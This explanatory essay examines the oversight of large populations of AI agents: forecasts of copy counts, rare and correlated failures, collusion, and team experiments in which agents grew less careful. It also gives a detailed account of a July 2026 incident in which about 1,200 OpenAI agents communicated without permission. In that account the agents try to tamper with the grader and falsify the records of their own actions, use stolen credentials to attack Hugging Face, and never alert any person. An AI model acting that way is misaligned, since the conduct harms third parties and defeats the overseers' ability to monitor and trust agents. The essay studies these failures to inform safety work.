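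Two years later, Dean forecast fewer but much faster copies. He thought a leading company could run 300,000 research agents at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of that year, using 6% of its computing power. The later forecast comes to about 260 million tokens a second, over 20 times the output in the illustration above. But he assumed that the company would design its own chips for the purpose, and that AI research would shrink the best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion within the year. His summary gives higher figures, about a million copies at 500 words a second, which would require more than twice the output in his table. Dean described his production forecasts as informed, but said that much of the rest depends on the scenario's very fast progress.

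Epoch AI instead asked how much work a real company's hardware could do in autumn 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, or 44% of its total. It used that figure and ChatGPT's traffic to estimate that GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The next step was to convert tokens into an equivalent number of human workers. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a working day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which is 3 to 33 times as many as the person would think in that time. On that basis, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90%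 interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do.

The illustration's hardware processes about a trillion tokens a day. By the same conversion, at GPT-5's rate, its 2.3 million copies would do the daily work of between 125,000 and 1.25 million people, so a population of agents may be much larger than the workforce it can replace.

Epoch AI's traffic estimate also suggests that one part of Amodei's definition is already within reach: "millions of instances" running at ten times human speed, the low end of his range. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, enough for more than 4 million copies at that speed if OpenAI had stopped serving customers. OpenAI could handle this volume partly because GPT-5 takes relatively little compute to run. Epoch AI assumed that it uses only 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. However,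 GPT-5 falls well short of a genius, and a model that didn't might need more hardware.

Forecasts for later years depend heavily on how much computation a future model will need to run. For 2030, *Counting AGIs* produced estimates from about 8,000 copies to 6 billion. The high estimate assumes that a token takes no more computation to produce than in GPT-4's time, while developers' hardware grows enormously. The low one keeps GPT-3's ratio of training computation to the computation for running one token, which is about 900 billion to one. The essay presents this as its least preferred method and describes it as odd that the answer is the same for a model of any size. Model size doesn't matter because the ratio is three times the number of training tokens. GPT-3 trained on only about 300 billion tokens. With 30 trillion, the low estimate rises to nearly 800,000 copies.

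| Estimate | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for GPT-4, in *Counting AGIs* | 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second | Only the hardware that trained it |
| *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, made in 2023 for 2030 | About 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed | Hardware on the scale of the training run |
| Dean, made in 2025 for late 2027 | 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second | 6% of one company's computing power; new chips; a much smaller model |
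| Epoch AI, for OpenAI in late 2025 | 7 million workers (400,000 to about 300 million) | All the chips that run models; only tasks AI can already do |

### Populations observed in 2026

The largest population of agents a developer has reported running for its own work is far smaller than these estimates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how the company uses and oversees its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The figure excludes agents on its other platforms and those that customers run.

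Thirty thousand agents is just over 1% of the 2.3 million copies in the example. If every agent wrote 50 tokens a second without a break, they would need about 13% of the example's hardware, but real agents spend some of their time waiting. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by Reuters, reports more than a billion agent decisions for the month. If those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each made one about every 80 seconds on average. A decision may involve a lot of reasoning, so this rate is weak evidence of how fast the agents think, but it suggests that they act much less often than their raw speed would allow.

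Projects in which many agents work on one problem are smaller still. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in August to speed up Anthropic's website and desktop app. At its peak, the effort had more than 150 threads of work running at once. Claude found the bottlenecks, wrote the fixes and watched each release, while engineers set the goals and approved every change. The work suited agents because each could measure whether its change had made the program faster. In July, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents running in a single test.

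In April, Anthropic gave nine agents an open problem in AI safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they shared findings through a common forum and closed 97% of the target performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people in a normal working week, and cost roughly $18,000. The result shows that a small group of agents can cooperate on research, but not that 900 agents would have solved the problem a hundred times faster.

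### Why output grows more slowly than the population

Agents speed up some parts of a job and leave others unchanged. In METR's July 2026 analysis, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR inferred that researchers' total output had more than doubled, assuming each line was as useful as before. In a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard way for economists to combine different kinds of work, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, then eight times the code with nothing else changed gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. The investor Tunguz found a weaker return in OpenAI's figures, where a 40-fold rise in spending on computation accompanied only a threefold rise in work-hours. His comparison is only suggestive, because some of that money may have gone to larger models or longer reasoning rather than more agents.

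In AI research, agents and their experiments also need the same chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are the limiting factor, a developer should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as the best people's, because it already has enough ideas and needs the chips to test them. That conclusion is too strong, since agents can also find bugs and make experiments more efficient, and Anthropic evidently thinks 30,000 of them are worth the chips they use. But even Dean, who expected explosive progress, had the company in his forecast spend only 6% of its computing power on research agents and up to 35% on experiments, because it would have plenty of researchers but too few chips for their experiments.

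Some of the extra agents will repeat what others have done. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas, and each agent picks one at random. A hundred agents will try about 63 of them, and 300 agents will try about 95, so tripling the number of agents increases the number of ideas tried by only about half. Copies of one model will probably do worse, since they are likely to favour the same ideas. A shared forum like the one the nine agents used can reduce the duplication, although agents then have to spend time reading it.

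Researchers disagree about how much all this slows progress. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* read this as a gain of about 40-fold, but guessed that speeding up researchers' own work about 5-fold would be enough. In the autumn, Anthropic reported that its staff put their gain at 12-fold and that models were improving 1.9 times as fast, which is closer to Redwood's guess than to Anthropic's estimate.

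Extra copies are least useful for steps that have to happen in order. Suppose a project would take one agent 1,000 hours, including 100 hours of steps that each depend on the last. Ten agents could share the other 900 hours and finish in 190. A thousand agents would need almost 101 hours, while one agent working ten times as fast would finish in 100 if it never had to wait for anything outside. Dean expected developers to begin favouring speed over numbers by 2028 for this kind of reason. Faster agents would be harder for people to follow, even if their number stayed the same.

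## What changes when a population, not one model, must be controlled

In most safety testing, an evaluator gives tasks to one instance of a model, reads what it does, and decides whether the model is safe enough to use. The developer then runs copies of that model, and supervising a million of them is a different job from supervising one. Behaviour too rare to appear in a test can happen every day in a large population. Many copies can fail at the same moment for the same reason, and agents that work together can do harm that none of them would do alone.

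| | One instance | A population |
|---|---|---|
| What developers test | One copy's answers and actions | Also how copies behave in different jobs and in teams |
| What can fail | The model, by making a mistake or pursuing a harmful aim | Also the handover of work, shared files and the division of responsibility |
| How failures combine | They don't; each is a separate event | As a steady stream, as a sudden burst, or as a chain from agent to agent |
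| What people must watch | One record of actions | Every agent's record, and the messages and files that connect them |
| What "off" means | The instance has stopped | Every agent has stopped, including subagents, and nothing they started is still running |

### Rare failures become daily events

Suppose a model does something harmful in one task in a million, and each instance completes 100 tasks a day. These numbers are illustrative. A single instance would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to complete a million tasks, so a person supervising it might see one harmful act in a career. A million instances would complete 100 million tasks a day, about 100 of them harmful. At these rates, the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had working on one internal platform in August would commit about three harmful acts a day.

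The developer is unlikely to discover this failure by testing the model first. If each task has a chance p of harm, the chance of seeing at least one harmful act in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour. A 95% chance would require about 3 million tasks, which the million instances complete in their first 43 minutes of work.

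The damage from 100 harmful acts a day would depend on what the agents can access. Most might be as minor as deleting the wrong file, but a developer can't call a failure negligible just because it is rare.

### When copies fail together

The calculation so far treats each harmful act as an independent accident. The daily total then averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of the average), so nearly every day has between 70 and 130 incidents. The developer can hire enough people to deal with them.

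Copies of a model share weights, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead any other copy that receives it. This can lead to correlated failure, in which many instances fail in the same way at once because they share weights, training or inputs. The cause might be a faulty change to the instructions all the agents receive, or a false document they all consult.

Suppose such a trigger turns up on one day in 10,000 and makes each of the million agents commit one harmful act. The average is still 100 harmful acts a day, but the developer would typically see none for decades and then a million in one day. A review team sized for the average could not handle that day.

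Much weaker correlation also matters. If N tasks each have a chance p of harm, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them, the variance of the total is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If there are 100 million tasks a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an incident, a correlation of only one in a million between any two tasks raises the standard deviation of the daily incident count from 10 to about 100. The developer would then have many quiet days and some with several hundred incidents.

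Correlation also makes it less useful to have one copy check another. An independent checker that misses 10% of errors catches the other 90%, but a checker with exactly the same blind spots as the agent catches none of the agent's errors. Even separately trained models have many errors in common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

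### What testing one copy cannot show

A large enough test of one copy could in principle find a rare failure, but other problems depend on an agent's circumstances or its interactions with other agents.

Two instances with the same weights can behave differently because they have read different text. Amodei warned that testing might miss problems for this reason. A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. When the company's researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it would believe nobody was evaluating it, the model behaved worse. An agent that has worked for a week also has text in its memory or files that no evaluator gave it.

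Amodei's definition also allows groups of copies to receive extra training for particular jobs, and a test of the original model may not describe the result. In a small demonstration in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one version of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. When the two versions shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without the extra training.

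Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for cases where agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. They use "conflict" for cases where agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Collusion is cooperation between agents when people need them not to.

Miscoordination is the most obvious danger among agents that work for one developer, though Hammond and colleagues expect it to become less common as models get better at communicating. They don't expect conflict and collusion to become less common, and more capable agents may make both worse. A developer could create conflict by giving its teams separate targets and letting them compete for the same chips. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced of 15 models kept the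 resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Collusion is the greatest concern for oversight because developers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Systems can collude without anyone planning it. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues treat as a case of algorithms colluding. Those algorithms were far simpler than a language model, so the case shows that collusion doesn't require much intelligence, but it doesn't show that a monitor would collude with the agents it watches.

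Agents can also mislead one another without conflicting goals. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event in 2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Testing o3 alone might have revealed its habit of inventing things, but not that a whole team of agents could spend days on one invention.

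A false belief can spread quickly through a large population. If every agent that holds it passes it to one new agent in each round of messages, it goes from one agent to a million in 20 rounds. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single manipulated image affected a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with the network's size.

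### Experiments on teams of agents

Research led by Anthropic found that AI agents that follow their developer's rules when working alone can be less careful as a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten of the tasks asked for a consulting proposal and drew on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. One was based on Countrywide Financial, a lender that paid a settlement over discriminatory lending.

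The teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting tasks, ethics meant following the document of values Anthropic uses to train Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, proposals from a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than those from a team. Part of the gap came from refusals. When a single agent refused, the project ended, but when a member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

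An AI graded the proposals, which is a reason for caution, but people who rated 74 of them without knowing their origin found the same gap. Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap exists in some realistic situations, not that every model shows it.

Some of the same researchers then looked for the cause. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so a program that kept to the budget would miss at least half the cases.

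Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and five or less for two weaker models. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a developer can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from how a team did on a different job.

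Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. Each programmer wrote one part of the software. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility.

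Neither a group chat nor peer review among the agents reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any part, and have the manager write out the safety requirements at the start. This is encouraging because a well-run human team might do much the same. However, the experiment used teams of nine and treated the single agent's choice between lives and budget as correct.

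*Delegated Misalignment* (September 2026) tested six leading models on 49 hazardous tasks, with one agent handing work to another, and found that the individual models' safety training did not carry over to the pair.

Some effects appear only in groups of models. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* in which populations of language-model agents developed shared conventions that nobody had given them. The study also showed that a group can be biased even if no member is. Groups can also have abilities that their members lack. Hammond and colleagues recount an experiment in which a capable model with strong safeguards and a weaker model without them each succeeded less than 3% of the time at writing a kind of insecure code. When a person divided the work between them, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

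In that experiment, a person supplied the plan. The idea that a group of agents could form a harmful goal of its own is more speculative. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, but that was before the July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents.

### Why copies may be easier to control

A population of copies also has advantages for its supervisors. An AI developer that finds a fault in training can correct one model and load the new file everywhere, whereas an airline would have to retrain every pilot. If the developer has saved the state of an agent that misbehaved, it can run the agent again from that point with one detail changed to find out what caused the behaviour, which nobody can do with an employee.

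Rare behaviour is also easier to study in a large population. In the earlier example, a million instances produce about 100 harmful acts a day. If monitoring caught only 5% of them, the developer would still have about 150 cases to study after a month, while someone with a single instance would typically wait decades for the first. A large population could therefore become safer than a small one, if early failures do little damage and the developer acts on them.

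This works best for failures that are frequent, small and easy to recognise. It does little to prevent a sudden burst of failures, because there may be no earlier cases to learn from. A model that behaved well until it had a good opportunity to do harm would, until then, have the same clean record as a safe one.

Updating every copy quickly is also risky, because a bad update can spread as fast as a good one. Hammond and colleagues suggest introducing updates gradually, which gives the developer time to notice a problem but leaves some agents running the old model for longer. Retraining the model may not help much if the fault lies in how a team of agents divides its work.

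### Can AI systems keep one another in check?

Amodei thinks we can't rely on AI systems to restrain one another as rival states do, though some people hope that if one tried to seize power, the others would stop it. He argued that while people vary enormously, AI developers use broadly similar training methods, which may fail in correlated ways. Because training is so expensive, most systems may also be built from a few base models. He added that some technologies favour the attacker, so even a small share of misaligned agents might do more damage than the others could prevent.

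The argument about correlation is very strong within one developer's population. If training gave the model a harmful aim, the copies guarding against that aim would probably have it too. The copies might also find it easy to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent facing a near-identical agent may reason that both will make the same choice, which gives each a reason to cooperate even if they can't communicate.

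The evidence is more mixed for models from different developers. Kim and colleagues' finding about shared wrong answers supports Amodei, as does the AI Village, where using a mix of models did not stop the search for the missing list. But Hammond and colleagues report an experiment that points the other way. Groups of agents played a game that rewarded selfishness, and new agents inherited the strategies of successful ones. Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. Similar training methods evidently produced quite different dispositions. Still, models that differ on average can share a particular weakness, which is the kind of failure Amodei had in mind.

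His point about attackers doesn't depend on correlation. If stopping one attacker takes 100 defenders, then 1% of a population can keep all the rest busy. He gave no estimate of this ratio, and it could be much more favourable to the defenders, especially if they have more computing power.

Amodei claimed only that AI systems may fail together, but that possibility is reason enough not to depend on a balance between them. A second model can still be a useful check. A monitor trained differently from the agents it watches will probably share some of their blind spots, but it can catch errors that another copy of the agents would miss.

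### Amodei's four defences

Amodei proposed four kinds of defence against AI systems that act against people's wishes.

- Training. Developers should learn to shape a model's character and values reliably. Anthropic does this partly with Claude's constitution, the document of values mentioned above.
- Interpretability. Researchers should study the computations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does, and what it might do in situations they can't test.
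- Monitoring. Developers should watch how their models behave in real use, both inside the company and outside, and publish the problems they find.
- Coordination. Companies and governments should act together, because careful developers can't protect everyone from careless ones. Amodei wanted to start with laws that require developers to be open about their safety work, such as California's SB 53.

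Training acts on the model, so any improvement reaches all its copies. Interpretability also mainly concerns the model, although researchers can examine a running instance. Monitoring acts on the population because it tracks what the agents do. Coordination acts on developers, and through them on populations that Anthropic doesn't run.

The rare-failure calculation shows why the defences that act on the model can't be enough. Amodei thought it feasible in 2026 to train Claude so that it "almost never" goes against the spirit of its constitution. One harmful act in a million tasks would surely count as almost never, but at that rate a million agents would still commit 100 a day. Training single agents well also may not fix the problem that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams, unless developers train and study agents in teams too. Amodei's four defences don't include limits on what agents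 can reach or ways to stop them, though his summary mentions "safeguards" without saying which.

How much developers must rely on the other defences depends on how well training works. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic said it did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, methods much like those Anthropic already had are largely enough, and oversight is needed mostly for accidents, misuse and problems that arise in teams of models. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific work can prevent it. Oversight probably helps most here, because it limits the harm from imperfect models and shows researchers what to fix. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot reliably control systems much more capable than themselves. Oversight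 is needed most in this case, but it may at best provide evidence that developers should not build or run such systems.

### How far the comparison with a country goes

A country is a good comparison for the problem of organising so many agents. Reid and colleagues point out that several rules from human organisations carry over to agents. Managers can give each role only the permissions it needs, keep records, and prevent any one agent from both proposing and approving an important action. Teams of agents also have some of the same faults as teams of people, as the sepsis experiment showed.

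The comparison is less helpful where those rules assume that people think independently and fear punishment. Suppose an important action needs two approvals, and each approver wrongly accepts 1% of bad requests. Two approvers who judge independently would both accept one bad request in 10,000, but two copies that judge alike would both accept one in 100. The threat of dismissal or legal action deters employees, but Reid and colleagues note that it does not apply to agents, which may exist only for the length of a task. Agents can also spread a mistake through an organisation before any manager can step in.

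In other ways, a country would be harder to control than a datacenter. A national security adviser facing 50 million foreign geniuses could not read their messages, pause them all or change how they think. A developer owns the chips its agents run on, decides what each of them can see, and can replace the model they all share. These powers are the best reason to think people could govern such a population, but the developer loses them if the agents move to machines it doesn't control.

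## What about 1,200 OpenAI agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability contacted one another without permission, divided up work and tried to cheat on the test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case of a population of agents acting together against its developer's wishes. It began inside OpenAI's own systems, where the company had all of a developer's usual powers over its agents.

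Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. One was OpenAI's own technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was the other, and it focused on July 7 to 13. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). The accounts largely agree on what happened but differ on why.

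### The test

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some agents had enough computing budget to run for days.

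Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw the agent had to use couldn't lead to the hidden data. ExploitGym's designers put the share at 30–40%. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Both traits are useful in ordinary work, but a persistent agent given an impossible task has a lot of time to look for other ways to pass.

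### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on an internal service that all the sandboxes could reach. Within three hours, 53 agents were using the service as a message board and had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never joined.

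Within hours, the agents had also found a way to work out the hidden data for any task without solving it. They could have submitted the result and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had found it, according to Wijk and colleagues. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the grader would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't solved the task. Hundreds of them spent the next few days trying to get past the check they expected, by tampering with the programs they were supposed to attack, the grading, or the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of falsifying those records.

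The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private data from one of the company's servers. Another agent confirmed that the method worked, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some only briefly. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face, and agents were running their own commands on its servers. OpenAI later found that agents had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

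At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. They included several of the 11 main coordinators of the attack that the investigators identified, and the other coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20, when it began shutting the evaluations down.

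### How the agents organised themselves

Nobody at OpenAI had put any of these agents in charge of the others. About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. The new agent, which we can call the coordinator, decided to give work to other agents rather than do everything itself.

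The coordinator had no formal authority, but it had the notes, a plan and plenty of time. The other agents accepted its assignments even though they knew it only by a username. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they cooperated.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from close to 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others, which evidently spread the coordinator's plans well beyond the agents it wrote to. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere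 from about 15% to 50%.

In one project, for example, the agents tried to find out how the grader worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped work. On July 9, an agent proposed a way to send information back to the board at that point, and several others tried it with little success. The coordinator read their reports, put a series of agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit volunteers that were near the end of their budgets. A dozen or more agents offered to help one promising recruit, and after it submitted its answer, the board received part of the command that started the grader. This was a small result for so much effort, but an agent working alone could not have obtained it.

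The agents also developed rules for working together. They claimed ownership of shared resources, asked each other to wait, and let each other veto risky steps. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and took over the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a more serious step and went ahead when none replied. But agents also ignored requests to wait and overwrote one another's work.

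The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. The agent that first ran commands on the company's servers became one of the main coordinators, and others took on separate parts of the job, which they called "lanes". The original coordinator sent some assignments but seemed to lose interest when the search turned up nothing useful for its own plan. Stopping the original coordinator alone would probably not have stopped the attack. Activity fell sharply after the attack's leaders disappeared on July 12, but so many other agents stopped at about the same time that we can't tell how much losing the leaders mattered.

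### Agents that risked their own results

Some experiments could crash an agent's run or make its task impossible to complete. The group needed volunteers for these, and recruiters looked for agents with little to lose. Some of these agents had almost used up their budgets. Others had already seen the answer to their task and believed the grader would fail them for it.

Such an agent thought it was giving up very little. But recruiters also persuaded an agent that had a very large budget left and had hesitated because ending its run would forfeit any chance of success. Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the results would help hundreds of others and asked it to keep its promise. In its reasoning, the agent cited fairness and appeared to decide to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it did.

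Not every agent put the group first. The one that had proposed sending back information about the grader set up its own attempt but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

Wijk and colleagues describe the volunteers' behaviour as altruism towards peers. The transcripts support this as a description of how the agents reasoned and acted, but we can't tell from them whether the agents cared about one another in the way people do. Because an agent may sacrifice its own score to help other agents, a developer can't assume that agents with separate tasks and scores will have no reason to work together.

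### Why they attacked Hugging Face

The investigators concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Early reports had instead said that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, as Fortune (2026) wrote in late July and OpenAI said in much the same terms a month later. The investigators had an AI label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined the attack on the morning of July 11, allowing more than one reason per agent.

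| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computing resources or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or their share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
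| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents mainly wanted to learn about the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The timing also supports the investigators' explanation, since the board had a way to work out every answer two days before the attack. OpenAI's explanation is incomplete rather than wrong, because nearly all the agents also had some interest in solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. They also noticed that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful to share.

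These were the agents' immediate reasons, but their habits had formed earlier. In May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. OpenAI later discovered that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating in unauthorised ways. The more serious cases of such communication, such as passing on data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply during one of the training runs used to make the research model. Every copy of that model had the same training.

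### Agents that refused or held back

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few stopped for that reason. One acknowledged the problem and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part in it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea because it considered the email social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The third agent accepted the veto, although both were using a computer that agents had broken into. The group could evidently restrain its members from a particular action while encouraging them to do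 much worse things.

In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting the problem wasn't their task, and others reasoned that they had no way to report it, though they didn't look for one. One agent that found an exposed private key asked the other agents to contain the problem, as if the board were the proper authority.

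The great majority of the agents never considered contacting a human, though an obvious way to do so might have helped the few that did. The agents' reasoning resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of nine agents. But the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people. They aimed most of their deception at the grader they had imagined and at automated security checks.

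### What the incident shows about populations

Tests of a single agent could not have shown that hundreds of copies would form an organisation. The board did not depend on one unusual agent. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours before the founder did, and the founder did not know about it. Two agents also independently thought of personal inboxes. If the founder had solved its task or given up, another copy would probably have done something similar.

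The copies also worked together easily. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Unlike people who join an organisation, they needed very little time to learn how their colleagues think.

What the agents learned could also outlast them. The founder's notes allowed the coordinator to continue its work, and the board kept discoveries available to later agents. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. Even after ending every run, a developer may still have to find what the agents stored for others to use.

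The incident is weaker evidence that such groups are competent. By July 13 the agents had found no general way past the grader, and they were wrong about what it checked. Like the AI Village agents with their missing list, they did a large amount of work based on a false belief. The investigators could not determine how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. They also relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and warned that those readers may have overstated how coordinated the group was.

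These agents fell far short of Amodei's "country of geniuses", but some of them found previously unknown security flaws, and together they broke into a real company. A population of AI agents can therefore do serious harm well before it meets his definition.

### The dispute over its meaning

OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" and attributed it to impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. In its preliminary tests, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in OpenAI's products. With enough agents, though, the total number of compromises could be just as high.

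The setting was unusual, since few agents are given a hacking task with their safeguards off. But the notes in May came from training runs that had nothing to do with hacking. One agent needed a missing scientific file, and another, which first wrote to the shared service by accident, was trying to complete a spreadsheet. Agents in ordinary jobs will often run into broken links and missing files, so unauthorised communication looks less like an outlier than the attack it led to. OpenAI described the attack as the first known case of a collective of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

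Others thought people were making too much of the hack. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published before the investigators' report, argued that little about it was new. That claim is harder to defend now that we know how many agents took part and how they organised themselves. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. His point about intent still fits most of the transcripts. By contrast, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in the first days after the disclosure that few people seemed ready to face the hack's implications.

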